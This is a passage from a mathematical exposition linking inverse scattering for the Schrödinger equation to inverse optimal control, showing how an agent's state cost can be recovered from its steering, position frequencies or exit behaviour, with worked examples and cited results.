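Isaev then showed, by a counting argument, that a better proof could not remove the logarithm. As the tolerated error shrinks, the number of clearly different potentials grows faster than the number of data sets an observer could tell apart, so two clearly different potentials must share nearly the same data. This remains true when the data cover a whole interval of energies. Isaev's theorem allows two potentials with one continuous derivative to differ by at least 0.001 somewhere while their data differ by at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

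Higher energies help more than extra decimal places. Qiu, Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Uniqueness and stability for inverse potential scattering with multiple wavenumbers*, consider bounded potentials in three dimensions that decay exponentially, with scattering data in all directions over a band of wave numbers up to k_max. Their bound depends on how smooth the difference between the potentials is. For one convenient degree of smoothness it becomes

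squared error ≤ C [k_max ε² + 1/(k_max + log log(M/ε))],

where M is a constant. Take M = 1. Improving the data from ε = 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ raises the double logarithm from 3.1 to 3.8, which hardly changes the second term. Raising k_max from 10 to 20 adds 10 to the same denominator. It also doubles the noise term, so the gain lasts only while ε is small. The result is compatible with Isaev's, because for a fixed band the error still shrinks extremely slowly as the data improve.

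*Instability in the Gel'fand inverse problem at high energies* (2012) describes a similar improvement for measurements on the boundary of a body. As the energy rises, the bound on the reconstruction error changes from logarithmic in the data error to a power of it. For piecewise-constant conductivities, there is a bound proportional to the data error, though its constant can be large. Prior knowledge can also improve stability. Airapetyan and colleagues found that their program recovered a potential with an error of about 10⁻¹⁴ when it started from a guess with an error of about 10⁻¹.

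### Knowing part of the potential

Prior knowledge can also replace missing bound-state data. Suppose the observer knows that the potential is zero for x > 0 and sends waves in from the right. A free wave stays free in that region, so K(x, y) = 0 there, and the Marchenko equation reduces to F(s) = 0 for s > 0. Written out, this is

Σ cₙ² e^(−κₙs) = −(1/2π) ∫ R(k) e^(iks) dk, for s > 0.

The right-hand side depends only on the reflection coefficient R. A sum of decaying exponentials has just one set of rates and weights, so R now also determines the bound-state energies and the norming constants. If R = 0, the sum is zero and there are no bound states, so an invisible well must have tails on both sides.

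Bastille and Rybkin allow the known half, x > 0, to contain any potential that decays as the Faddeev condition requires. They subtract the reflection coefficient of this half alone from the measured one. The difference extends to complex wave numbers even when neither coefficient does, and a determinant formula then gives the potential for x < 0, which need not decay. In reflection seismology, the known half is the shallow ground and the unknown half is the deeper layers. In neutron reflectometry, the known half is a coating that experimenters apply to the unknown material.

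For waves on a half-line, it is enough to know that the potential vanishes beyond some finite distance. The data are then the scattering matrix S(k), which despite its name is a single complex number of size 1 at each real k and carries the phase shift. Aktosun and Papanicolaou (2014), in *Transmission Eigenvalues for the Selfadjoint Schrödinger Operator on the Half Line*, show that for such potentials the poles of S(k) at k = iκₙ, with κₙ > 0, are exactly the bound states. The residue at each pole, which measures its strength, gives the norming constant:

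cₙ² = −i Res S(iκₙ).

S(k) therefore determines the potential, provided the observer knows the boundary condition at x = 0. The same equation arises when researchers infer the shape of a human vocal tract from sound pressure at the mouth. *Inverse Problem with Transmission Eigenvalues for the Discrete Schrödinger Equation* (Aktosun and Papanicolaou, 2015) proves the corresponding result for a potential on a lattice.

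Without a cutoff, an observer can't reliably read the poles of S(k) as bound states, as Sukumar's pair of potentials shows. Both potentials have tails, and their common S(k) has poles at k = i and k = 2i. The well has a bound state at i but none at 2i, and the barrier has none at either.

### When a limit on size is enough

Aktosun's *Inverse Scattering on the Line with Incomplete Scattering Data* covers a case with even weaker data, in which the observer has no bound-state data and knows only the ratio D(k) = L(k)/T(k), where L is the reflection coefficient for waves from the left and T is the transmission coefficient. The ratio determines the strength of transmission, since |T|² = 1/(1 + |D|²), but not its full phase.

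If the observer knows nothing else about the potential, each permitted number N of bound states leaves 2N free parameters, an energy and a norming constant for each state. If the potential vanishes for x < 0, D determines the norming constants, and only the N energies remain free, within certain intervals. If it also vanishes for x > 1, the energies must come from a discrete list that the observer can compute from D, so the candidate potentials no longer form a continuous family.

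Aktosun chooses among them by the size of the potential, ‖q‖ = (∫ q² dx)^(1/2). Adding a bound state with energy −κ² raises ∫ q² dx by exactly 16κ³/3, whatever the norming constant. For the wells above, the integral is 16/3 for −2 sech² x, with κ = 1, and (16/3)(1 + 8) = 48 for −6 sech² x, with κ = 1 and 2. Rundell and Sacks had shown in 1994 that D determines a sufficiently small potential, without saying how small. D determines the potential exactly when the observer's upper limit on ‖q‖ is below the size of the second-smallest candidate.

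Aktosun's examples start from the ratio D that a square well on the interval from 0 to 1 would produce. For a well of depth 5, there are two candidates, each with one bound state: the square well, of size 5, and another potential of size 4.83. At depth 20, the candidates are the square well, of size 20, and a potential of size 6.25 without bound states. At depth 130, there are ten candidates: one has no bound states, five have two bound states each, and four have four each. The smallest candidate has size 23.97 and the next has size 64.51. The square well, of size 130, is the seventh smallest.

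An upper limit on size can single out only the smallest candidate. If the true potential is the square well of depth 5, any correct limit is at least 5, so it allows both candidates. An observer who picks the smaller one anyway is adding a preference for small potentials, much as Ng and Russell added a preference among the rewards that fit the behaviour.

| Data available | Prior knowledge | What the data determine |
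|---|---|---|
| R(k) at all k | Faddeev condition | The potential if it has no bound states; otherwise an energy and a norming constant stay free for each |
| R(k) and the bound-state energies | Faddeev condition | The potential up to one norming constant per bound state |
| R(k) at all k | Potential known for x > 0 | The whole potential |
| Phase shift at all k, for one l | Rapid decay only | A phase-equivalent family |
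| S(k) on a half-line | Zero beyond a finite distance; known boundary condition | The whole potential |
| Phase shifts at one energy, for all l | Spherical symmetry; zero beyond a finite radius | The whole potential, but very unstably |
| L(k)/T(k) at all k | Zero outside a known interval | A discrete set of candidates |
| L(k)/T(k) at all k | The same, plus a size limit below the second-smallest candidate | The whole potential |

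## An agent whose cost is a potential in a Schrödinger equation

An agent whose cost corresponds exactly to a potential in a Schrödinger equation moves under a combination of its own steering and random noise. An observer who knows how the agent steers at every point can compute its cost from a one-line formula. This works even for potentials that reflect no waves.

### From the agent's cost to a linear equation

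Let the agent live on a line, with a position X that changes according to

dX = u dt + dW.

Here u is the control, the velocity at which the agent steers, and W is Brownian motion, a random motion whose displacement over a time t has variance t. When u is zero, the agent's motion is pure noise. The cost per unit time is ½u² for the agent's effort plus a state cost f(X) that depends on its position X. Where f is negative, it acts as a reward.

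Suppose the task ends at time T. Write J(x, t) for the lowest expected cost still to come when the agent is at x at time t. This is the cost-to-go, which is minus the value function. Over a short time dt the agent pays (½u² + f)dt, while J changes on average by (∂J/∂t + uJ' + ½J'')dt. The term ½J'' comes from the noise. Under the best control, the payment and the change in J cancel:

0 = ∂J/∂t + f + ½J'' + min over u of [½u² + uJ'].

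This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. The minimum lies at u = −J', so the agent steers downhill on J, and the equation becomes

−∂J/∂t = f + ½J'' − ½(J')².

The square makes it nonlinear. Now substitute ψ = exp(−J). Then J' = −ψ'/ψ and J'' = −ψ''/ψ + (ψ'/ψ)², the two squares cancel, and what remains is linear:

2 ∂ψ/∂t = −ψ'' + 2fψ.

The right-hand side equals the left-hand side of the Schrödinger equation with potential q = 2f. The control is u = ψ'/ψ = (log ψ)'.

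*A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2005) used this substitution to turn a broad class of control problems into linear ones. It credits the logarithm to Schrödinger and its first use in control theory to Wendell Fleming in 1978. If the noise has variance ν per unit time and effort costs ½Ru², substituting J = −Rν log ψ still cancels the squares and gives the potential 2f/(Rν²). This always works in one dimension, but in several dimensions it works only if the cost of control is high in directions with little noise and low in directions with a lot. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the approach back to attempts from the 1960s onwards to explain quantum mechanics through random motion.

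Unlike a quantum wave function, the agent's ψ spreads like heat and does not oscillate, because its equation has no factor i in front of the time derivative. For a state cost that is never negative, Kappen interprets ψ using a particle that moves freely and disappears at the rate f(x). If there is no final cost, ψ(x, t) is the probability that such a particle, starting at x at time t, survives until T. The agent steers in the direction that increases this probability, in proportion to the probability's relative slope.

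### The policy over a long horizon

Far from the deadline, the control stops depending on time. Each solution of

−φ'' + 2fφ = Eφ

contributes a term e^(−E(T−t)/2) φ(x) to ψ. When a lot of time remains, the term with the lowest energy E₀ outweighs the others. Its solution φ₀ is the ground state, which is positive everywhere, and the control settles down to

u = (log φ₀)'.

Since J = −log ψ, the cost then accumulates at the constant rate c = E₀/2, and no control achieves a lower average cost. In *Quantum Ground States from Reinforcement Learning*, Barr, Gispen and Lamacraft (2020) used this fact to apply the correspondence in the opposite direction. They trained a neural network to steer through a known potential at low average cost, and calculated the ground-state energy of a quantum system from that cost. The agent's positions have density φ₀², which in quantum mechanics is the probability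 density of the particle's position.

Claeys, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Schrödinger Eigenfunction Method for Long-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove a precise version of the long-horizon claim. The two main conditions are that any drift in the free motion is the gradient of some function, and that the resulting potential is bounded below, is locally square-integrable and grows to infinity in every direction. The energies then form a discrete list E₀ < E₁ ≤ …, the ground state is unique, and the optimal control differs from (log φ₀)' by terms that shrink like e^(−(E₁−E₀)(T−t)/2).

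The quadratic cost f = ½x² satisfies these conditions. Its potential, x², is that of the harmonic oscillator, which has energies 1, 3, 5, … and ground state e^(−x²/2). The long-run control is u = −x, a linear control law of the kind Kalman studied. The effect of the deadline fades at least as fast as e^(−(T−t)).

No potential meets both the growth condition and the Faddeev condition, because the first requires it to grow at large distances and the second requires it to fade. The theorem of Claeys and colleagues therefore covers none of the potentials that the scattering theorems cover. For a cost that fades, we have to check the ground-state policy directly.

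### Reading the cost off the policy

Inverting the relation takes two differentiations. Since φ₀' = uφ₀, we have φ₀'' = (u' + u²)φ₀. Putting this into the equation for φ₀ gives

f(x) = ½u(x)² + ½u'(x) + c.

The policy at every x thus determines the state cost f up to the constant c, which doesn't affect the optimal policy in a task without an end. If the observer also knows that f goes to zero far away, c must be −½u², where u is the control there.

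This problem is much easier than inverse scattering, where the data come only from outside the potential. Here the observer knows the relative slope of one solution, φ₀, at every point inside the potential. Any solution without zeros would be enough, because dividing its second derivative by the solution gives q minus a constant. Two phase-equivalent wells, which no measurement of phase shifts can distinguish, therefore produce agents that steer differently.

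The observer does not even need to see the agent steer. If p(x) is the fraction of time it spends near x, per unit length, then φ₀ = √p and

f = (√p)''/(2√p) + c.

An accurate enough record of where the agent spends its time is all that is needed to recover its cost, but the recovery involves taking a second derivative, which amplifies errors. If the recorded frequencies contain a spurious 2% ripple with a wavelength of 0.5, the inferred cost is wrong by up to 0.79 near the point where the agent spends most of its time. Halving the wavelength quadruples the error. This instability is mild compared with the exponential instability of scattering at a fixed energy.

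The formula also assumes that the agent is far from any deadline. Kappen's example of two narrow slits shows what happens otherwise. The agent must pass through an opening at x = −1 or x = 1 after a time s, and until then every position costs the same. With unit noise and unit effort cost, its best control is

u = [tanh(x/s) − x]/s.

At x = 0.5 with two time units left, this is −0.13, so the agent moves towards the middle, away from the nearer slit. With half a unit left it is 0.52, towards the slit. Noise makes an early choice wasteful, so the agent delays choosing until s is about 1. An observer who took the steering at s = 2 for a settled policy would infer that being at x = 4 costs 1.04 more per unit time than being at 0, when the true difference is nil. The remedy is to watch how the control changes with time. With U = −J, the full formula is

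f = ∂U/∂t + ½U'' + ½(U')²,

and here it correctly gives zero everywhere before the slits.

### An agent in a reflectionless well

Take the state cost f(x) = −sech²(x − a). The agent earns up to 1 per unit time for being at a and less as it moves away. The potential is 2f = −2 sech²(x − a), the reflectionless well with κ = 1. Its ground state is sech(x − a), with energy −1, so the policy is

u = −tanh(x − a).

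The agent pushes towards a at a speed of at most 1. If a = 3, it steers right at speed 0.995 when x = 0 and 0.76 when x = 2, does nothing when x = 3, and steers left at speed 0.76 when x = 4. In the long run it gains ⅔ per unit time and loses ⅙ to effort, for a net gain of ½, which agrees with c = E₀/2 = −½.

A reflection experiment on this potential returns R = 0 and so reveals neither the well nor a. The observer of the agent finds a at once, because it is the point where the steering changes direction. The formula then gives the rest:

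½tanh²(x − a) − ½sech²(x − a) − ½ = −sech²(x − a).

The policy also determines the norming constant, which is missing from the reflection data. When the ground state is scaled so that its square integrates to 1, its tail on the far right is √2·e^a·e^(−x), and the norming constant is the factor √2·e^a. For a = 3 this is √2·e³, the value found earlier for the well centred at 3.

This well fades, so it fails the growth condition and the theorem of Claeys and colleagues does not apply. A direct check goes as follows. Suppose there is no final cost, so that ψ = 1 at time T. The function χ = ψ' + tanh(x − a)ψ then equals tanh(x − a) at time T. Substitution shows that, as the time left grows, χ obeys the ordinary heat equation, so its size never exceeds 1. Meanwhile, ψ is at least sech(x − a)·e^((T−t)/2), because that function solves the same equation and starts out no larger than 1. Since the control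 is ψ'/ψ = −tanh(x − a) + χ/ψ, it differs from −tanh(x − a) by at most

cosh(x − a)·e^(−(T−t)/2).

Ten time units before the end, at a distance of 1 from a, the difference is at most about 0.01.

### Inverse scattering as a design tool

Schneider, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal control from inverse scattering via single-sided focusing*, use inverse scattering to design an agent's cost rather than to recover it from behaviour. They look for a state cost that will bring the agent to a chosen target at a given time. They build on a result by the physicist James Rose, who showed that an incoming wave can be shaped so that it collapses to a sharp point after passing over a known potential. Schneider and colleagues instead fix the incoming wave and look for the potential that focuses it. The focused wave represents an agent that is almost certainly at the target.

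In one dimension and without bound states, the condition for the best focus is the Marchenko equation. They conclude that a unique state cost minimises the spread of the agent's final position around the target. This cost is the best one for the engineer's purpose, so its uniqueness does not help an observer who wants to recover the cost that an existing agent already has, whatever its purpose. They also use the Schrödinger equation with the factor i, so their potential is not simply 2f, and converting it into a state cost also requires the solution of the control problem.

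In their numerical test, Schneider and colleagues optimised a potential by gradient descent instead of solving the Marchenko equation, because they found it hard to obtain the reflection coefficient and any bound states from the agent's starting distribution. The agent had to cross a two-dimensional maze on a grid of 51 × 51 cells, from the top left corner to the bottom right, without touching a wall. They started with a quadratic potential and solved the Schrödinger equation at each step, using the 15 lowest-energy solutions. The resulting agent avoided the barriers and arrived close to the target. The test supports optimising a potential through a Schrödinger solver, but provides no evidence about the Marchenko method.

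### Inferring costs from recorded moves

Real records consist of separate observations, so applying the theory to data requires a discrete-time version. Emanuel Todorov introduced one in 2006 and developed it in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009). Without control, the system moves from state x to state x' with probability p(x'|x). The agent can replace these probabilities with π(x'|x), at a cost equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σ π log(π/p), which measures how much π differs from p. It also incurs a state cost f(x). For the diffusion on a line, the divergence over a short time step becomes the quadratic effort cost ½u² multiplied by the length of the step.

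Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a coin that is fair unless the agent changes its odds. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The agent could rule out heads, but its best choice is to reduce the probability of heads to 0.27, because changing the odds further would cost more than it saves. An observer can recover the difference in cost from the agent's chosen probabilities by taking the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is about 1.

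Over many steps, set z(x) = exp(−J(x)). The best transition probabilities are

π(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / Σ p(y|x) z(y), summed over all next states y,

and if the agent minimises its average cost c, then z obeys the linear equation

e^(f(x)−c) z(x) = Σ p(y|x) z(y).

This is the discrete counterpart of the ground-state equation.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, turned the theory into a method for inferring costs. They write that the cost and value functions are "uniquely defined given the policy" in this class, unlike in ordinary Markov decision processes. This follows from the formula for π. Dividing the observed π by the known p gives z for all the states reachable from x, up to a common factor. If the reachable sets overlap enough to link all the states, only one factor remains for the whole problem, and it cancels when the linear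 equation is solved for f. Only the constant c is then undetermined. If the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, c is zero, and the costs before the goal have no free constant either, because an extra cost per step would give the agent a reason to reach the goal sooner.

Their algorithm looks for the cost-to-go that makes the recorded moves most probable, which means minimising

Σ a(x)J(x) + Σ b(x) log Σ p(y|x) e^(−J(y)),

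where a(x) counts the moves that arrive at x and b(x) the moves that leave it. This function is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. It also depends only on the two counts and not on which departure went with which arrival. Once J is known, the linear equation gives f directly. Earlier methods guessed a cost, solved the whole control problem for it, compared the result with the data and tried again.

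Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and co-workers proposed in 2008, assumes that each extra unit of cost makes a path less probable by a factor of e. Using the same analysis, Dvijotham and Todorov were the first to identify the control problem that such an agent would be solving. It is the problem above, with free motion that takes every available step with equal probability. That is a poor assumption for a physical system, where gravity and momentum favour some movements over others.

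Dvijotham and Todorov tested the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum, using exact transition probabilities from an optimal controller in the assumed class. It recovered the policy with a relative error below 10⁻⁹. The recovered policy had an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 and 57.21 for the policies produced by two earlier methods. This confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. In a second, harder test, the data came from an ordinary Markov decision process on a grid, which is outside the class. The inferred policy had a cost 6% higher than the best policy on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% higher at size 40. The inferred value function looked very similar to the true one, while Ng and Russell's heuristic gave a quite different one. But Dvijotham and Todorov offer no guarantee for data from outside the class, and recovering a good policy is weaker evidence that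 the method works than recovering the correct cost would be.

Both tests also used exact frequencies for every state. Ha and Choi (2016), in *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets*, point out that real demonstrations leave many states unvisited, where the value function cannot be computed. They fill the gaps by assuming that the value function is a combination of a few smooth functions adapted to the free motion. The agent in the reflectionless well would leave little data far from a, since it spends only 0.5% of its time more than 3 units away and 0.009% more than 5 units away.

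### Inferring a value function from positions alone

Nakano (2026), in *An inverse-stochastic-control Galerkin estimator for drift potentials*, works in continuous time and uses only the agent's positions, which may come at irregular intervals. The observed motion is

dX = ∇U dt + σ dW,

where σ is the strength of the noise. Nakano treats the drift ∇U as the control of an agent with quadratic effort cost, which makes U its value function. The state cost then follows from the full formula above, with σ² multiplying the term in U''.

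To find U, Nakano measures how far the observed behaviour is from optimal under each candidate cost. This suboptimality gap is the expected cost of the behaviour minus the lowest cost any control could achieve. It is never negative, and is zero exactly when the behaviour is optimal for that candidate. Nakano writes U as a weighted sum of chosen functions, which makes the gap a quadratic function of the weights, so solving one system of linear equations gives the weights that minimise it.

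Nakano remarks that a zero gap does not imply a unique cost, since other costs may also make the observed behaviour optimal. The range of such costs depends on which candidates the observer allows. If the effort cost is not fixed, a cost of zero for everything gives a zero gap for any behaviour, the same degeneracy that Ng and Russell encountered. If effort is fixed at ½|u|² and the agent reaches every state, the cost is determined up to an added term that depends on time alone and a constant in the final cost. Nakano obtains unique weights by requiring the gradients of the chosen functions to be linearly independent over the states the agent visits.

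In simulations of a particle that moves between two preferred places, the error in U with 10,000 recorded paths was between 0.0007 and 0.0008 for recording intervals of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 time units. A standard method that estimates velocities from successive positions had an error of 0.032 at the longest interval, and more data did not reduce it. Errors in the state cost can be larger than those in U, because the state cost also depends on the second derivative of U.

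Nakano also applied the method to Pepper, an African buffalo in Kruger National Park whose GPS collar recorded 1,725 positions over 250 days. Nobody knows Pepper's true value function, so Nakano could compare the result only with a simpler estimate based on the density of positions. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.37 for Pepper and 0.67 for Cilla, a second buffalo with regular records. These results show that the method runs on irregular field data, but not that it recovers a buffalo's true value function.

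In two or more dimensions, behaviour can contradict the model. With equal noise in all directions and no drift in the free motion, the long-run control is the gradient of log φ₀, so an optimal agent never steers in circles. Persistent circulation would refute the assumption of a pure state cost. This test is not available on a line, because every smooth policy that keeps the agent from wandering off is optimal for the cost that the inversion formula gives. Nakano's estimator does not detect circulation. When Nakano added rotation to a simulated drift until it made up 85% of the drift's mean square, the estimator recovered U about as well as before, and detecting the rotation took a separate calculation.

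### What the observer has to know beforehand

The inversion formula gives one answer because the observer has already fixed the strength of the noise, the free motion, the cost of effort, the absence of discounting, and a remaining cost that depends only on the state. The table shows how changing one of the first four assumptions affects the inferred cost. The observed motion is the same in every row, with a mean velocity of −tanh d at a displacement d = x − a from the centre. Each result follows from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, up to a constant.

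| Assumption about the agent | Inferred state cost |
|---|---|
| Noise variance 1, free motion without drift, effort cost ½u², no discounting | −sech² d |
| Noise variance 2 | −1.5 sech² d |
| Free motion that already drifts at −½ tanh d | −0.625 sech² d |
| Effort cost ¼u⁴ | ¾ tanh⁴ d − 1.5 tanh² d sech² d |
| Costs discounted at a rate of 0.1 | −sech² d + 0.1 log cosh d |

The first two changes alter only the depth of the well. The quartic effort cost changes its shape, giving it two minima, 0.66 on either side of a, and a local maximum at a. With discounting, the equation for ψ is no longer linear, as Todorov notes, but the cost still has an explicit formula, and it keeps rising with distance instead of levelling off.

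An observer can check some of these assumptions. The noise can be estimated from how far the agent strays over short intervals, as Nakano did for Pepper using 400 pairs of positions exactly one hour apart. The free motion is harder to check because the recorded velocity is the sum of drift and steering, and an observer who does not know the drift cannot separate them. Noise and control must also act in the same directions, which Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, name as the key requirement. A car that the wind pushes sideways, but whose engine can only push it forwards, does not meet this requirement.

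The assumption that the remaining cost depends only on the state excludes the most rival objectives. For example, suppose an agent's cost per unit time is ½(u + tanh(x − a))², with no separate cost for its position. It steers at −tanh(x − a) because any other velocity has a positive cost, and its behaviour matches that of the agent in the well at every point. This agent is the continuous counterpart of the driver who likes left turns. The observer can exclude it only by assuming that standing still takes no effort anywhere on the line.

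## Recovering a hidden cost from behaviour at a boundary

The inversion formula needs the agent's policy at every point, but an observer may see the agent only at the boundary of the region where it moves, like a physicist who reflects waves off an object. For one kind of agent, observations at the boundary are enough to recover the whole state cost, provided the observer can vary the agent's cost per unit time.

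### An agent that can leave

We derived the model below by combining the logarithmic substitution with published theorems about the Schrödinger equation. The original publications do not apply these theorems to agents.

An agent moves on the half-line x ≥ 0 according to dX = u dt + dW and leaves for good when it reaches 0. Until then it pays

½u² + f(X) + E

per unit time. The state cost f is never negative and has a finite integral. The time cost E > 0 is a charge that the observer knows and can set, like a parking fee. With no deadline, the cost-to-go J depends only on position, and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is 0 = f + E + ½J'' − ½(J')². Substituting ψ = exp(−J) gives

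−ψ'' + 2fψ = −κ²ψ, with κ² = 2E.

This is the Schrödinger equation with potential q = 2f at the negative energy −κ². Most of its solutions grow exponentially, but the agent's ψ cannot, because J is never negative and so ψ never exceeds 1. The agent's ψ is therefore the decaying solution, which is unique up to a constant factor. With the scaling ψ(0) = 1, ψ(x) is the probability that Kappen's disappearing particle, now with the rate f(x) + E, reaches the exit from x.

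The control is u = ψ'/ψ, as before. At the exit it equals

m(−κ²) = ψ'(0)/ψ(0),

which mathematicians call the Weyl function, or m-function, of the potential. A fixed payment on leaving would multiply ψ by a constant and cancel from this ratio, so exit behaviour carries no information about such a payment.

If f = 0, then ψ = e^(−κx) and the agent steers towards the exit at speed κ from wherever it is. A state cost makes it hurry more. For f(x) = 1/(1 + x)², the decaying solution is proportional to e^(−κx)[1 + 1/(κ(1 + x))], and

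m(−κ²) = −κ − 1/(κ + 1).

The agent then leaves at speed 1.5 when E = ½ (κ = 1) and at speed 3.25 when E = 4.5 (κ = 3).

### The Borg-Marchenko theorem

The Borg-Marchenko theorem states that two potentials on the half-line are equal if they have the same Weyl function m. According to *On Local Borg-Marchenko Uniqueness Results* (Gesztesy and Simon, 1999), Tikhonov proved a special case in 1949, Marchenko published the theorem in 1950, and Borg's proof appeared in 1952.

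The theorem concerns m at all complex energies, but an observer of the agent learns m only at negative energies. These values are enough because m is analytic away from the spectrum, which contains no negative energies when f ≥ 0. The values of an analytic function on any interval determine the rest of the function. Exit behaviour under every time cost therefore determines the state cost at every depth, and in principle any range of time costs is enough, however narrow.

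Exit behaviour under a single time cost E gives only one number, the exit speed. Suppose a second agent's state cost is 0.67 between x = 0 and x = 1 and zero beyond. At E = ½ it leaves at speed 1.5, as the first agent does, so an observer who uses only this time cost cannot tell the two apart. At E = 4.5 it leaves at speed 3.215, while the first agent leaves at 3.25. A scattering experiment at one energy gives a phase shift for each angular momentum, but an agent on a half-line provides no comparable set of measurements.

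The conditions on f can be loosened. The theorem needs a real potential that is integrable over every finite interval, but the potential need not decay to zero far from the exit. If the agent privately values its time at an unknown rate c, the recovered potential is 2f + 2c, and an observer who knows that f decays to zero can read c off far from the exit. The function f may also be negative in places the agent finds rewarding. An agent with a low time cost might then stay for ever, but it leaves if its time cost is above some threshold, and its behaviour at those higher time costs is enough to recover the potential.

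### Working inwards from the exit

Simon, in *A new approach to inverse spectral theory, I. Fundamental formalism*, gives a method of reconstruction that has a simple meaning for the agent. The agent's control at x is the exit control it would have if the exit were at x, because the ground it has already crossed no longer matters. Write m(−κ², x) for this control. For a continuous potential and large κ,

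m(−κ², x) ≈ −κ − q(x)/(2κ) = −κ − f(x)/κ.

An agent in a great hurry therefore reveals the state cost at the exit. In the example, the speed exceeds κ by 1/(κ + 1), and κ times this excess tends to 1, which is f(0), as κ grows.

To go deeper, the observer can use the Riccati equation

dm/dx = q(x) + κ² − m²,

which is the inversion formula from the previous section rearranged. Knowing q at the exit and m for every κ, the observer takes a small step inwards, computes the new m for every κ, reads off q there and continues.

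Simon made this idea rigorous by replacing m with a function A of a single depth-like variable α:

m(−κ²) = −κ − ∫₀^∞ A(α) e^(−2ακ) dα.

The formula is exact for an integrable potential when κ is more than half the integral of |q|. Gesztesy and Simon, in *A new approach to inverse spectral theory, II*, extend it, with a small error term, to every real potential that is integrable on finite intervals. Moving the exit to x changes A according to

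∂A/∂x = ∂A/∂α + ∫₀^α A(β, x) A(α − β, x) dβ,

and q(x) is the limit of A(α, x) as α goes to 0. The potential does not appear in this equation, so the observer can solve it from the exit data alone.

In the example, the excess speed 1/(κ + 1) corresponds to A(α) = 2e^(−2α) at the exit. The solution is

A(α, x) = 2/(1 + x)² · e^(−2α/(1 + x)).

At α = 0 this equals 2/(1 + x)², which is twice the state cost, as it should be.

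### How the information fades with depth

Gesztesy and Simon's proof uses an identity that compares two potentials. Scale both decaying solutions to 1 at the exit. Then

m₂ − m₁ = ∫₀^∞ (q₁ − q₂) ψ₁ψ₂ dx.

Compare an agent that has state cost f with one that has none, and approximate both solutions by e^(−κy). The result is Simon's first-order formula:

m(−κ²) ≈ −κ − ∫₀^∞ 2f(y) e^(−2κy) dy.

The departure from −κ is minus the Laplace transform of 2f. The factor e^(−κy) is the probability that a free particle crosses a distance y before the time cost removes it. It appears squared because a cost at depth y affects an agent at the exit only through excursions to y and back. The true departure is slightly smaller than the formula gives because the state cost discourages such excursions. In the example, the formula gives 0.257 at κ = 3, and the exact value is 0.25.

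Inverting a Laplace transform is unstable. Each measurement is an average of f over all depths, with weights that fall smoothly from the exit inwards. To isolate one thin layer, the observer has to subtract nearly equal averages, as with the contaminated tank. If one state cost stays at 1 between depths 2 and 3, and another oscillates between 0 and 2 there with a wavelength of 0.2, the exit controls differ by less than 0.01 at every time cost, to first order.

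A high time cost confines the information to the shallow layers. If two potentials agree down to depth a, the Riccati equation shows that the difference between their Weyl functions grows roughly like e^(2κx) with depth x, so the difference at the exit is about e^(−2κa) times the difference at a. The local Borg-Marchenko theorem, which Simon proved in 1998, gives the converse, that if the exit controls differ by no more than about e^(−2κa) as κ grows, the potentials agree down to a. This was the first improvement on the original theorem in more than 45 years, and the review *Inverse spectral theory as influenced by Barry Simon* (2010) calls it a considerable strengthening.

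Gesztesy and Simon's short proof of the converse starts from the identity above. They write the product ψ₁ψ₂ as e^(−2κx) plus a mixture of e^(−2κy) with y > x. The identity then becomes a Laplace transform over the interval from 0 to a, which can be as small as e^(−2κa) only if the transformed function is zero. Setting that function to zero gives an equation for q₁ − q₂ at each depth in terms of its values at shallower depths, and the only solution is q₁ − q₂ = 0.

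For a = 2 and κ = 3, the factor e^(−2κa) is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the actual difference can be even smaller. Suppose one agent has the state cost 1/(1 + x)² everywhere, and another has the same cost up to x = 2 and none beyond. Their exit controls differ by 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ at κ = 3. They differ by 0.006 at κ = ½, because an agent with a lower time cost goes further in.

Even 0.006 is hard to measure. With unit noise, an estimate of the agent's mean velocity from a total time t spent near the exit has a standard error of 1/√t. Reducing the error to 0.006 takes about 27,000 time units, and reducing it to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 5 × 10¹³.

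Waves avoid much of this trouble. Bastille and Rybkin write reflection coefficients in terms of Weyl functions. If free space lies to the left of 0 and a wave arrives from there, its reflection coefficient is

L(k) = (ik − m(k²))/(ik + m(k²)).

The physicist measures this function at real k, where it is close to a Fourier transform of the potential. The observer of the agent obtains it at k = iκ, where decaying factors replace the oscillating ones and the Fourier transform becomes a Laplace transform. A real k would require E = −k²/2, which would reward the agent for staying. The agent could then wander out to where f is negligible and collect reward forever, so no finite cost-to-go would exist. An optimal agent of this kind therefore never produces the more stable data at real k.

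### Crowds of interacting agents

Mathematicians have studied a related problem for mean field games, which model so many agents that no single one affects the crowd. Caines, Huang and Malhamé introduced these games in 2006, as did Lasry and Lions independently. The applications include traffic, crowds of pedestrians and financial markets. Each agent pays a running cost F(x, ρ) that depends on the density ρ of agents around it, and a terminal cost G(x, ρ) at time T. With noise of variance 2 per unit time and effort cost ½|u|², an equilibrium satisfies

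−∂J/∂t − ΔJ + ½|∇J|² = F(x, ρ), with J = G(x, ρ) at time T,

∂ρ/∂t − Δρ − div(ρ∇J) = 0, with ρ = ρ₀ at time 0,

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in space. The first equation runs backwards from the deadline and gives each agent's best control, −∇J. The second carries the crowd forward under that control. The logarithmic substitution no longer produces a linear equation, because F depends on the crowd and the crowd depends on J.

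Liu, Mou and Zhang (2022), in *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games*, proved the first uniqueness theorems for the running cost F and the terminal cost G. Their boundary is the start of the game, where the observer learns the cost-to-go J(x, 0) at every x in a periodic region, for every starting distribution ρ₀. If F is known, these data determine G. If F does not depend explicitly on time, they determine both. As motivation, Liu and colleagues suggest a market in which customers know the selling price of a product but not what it cost to make.

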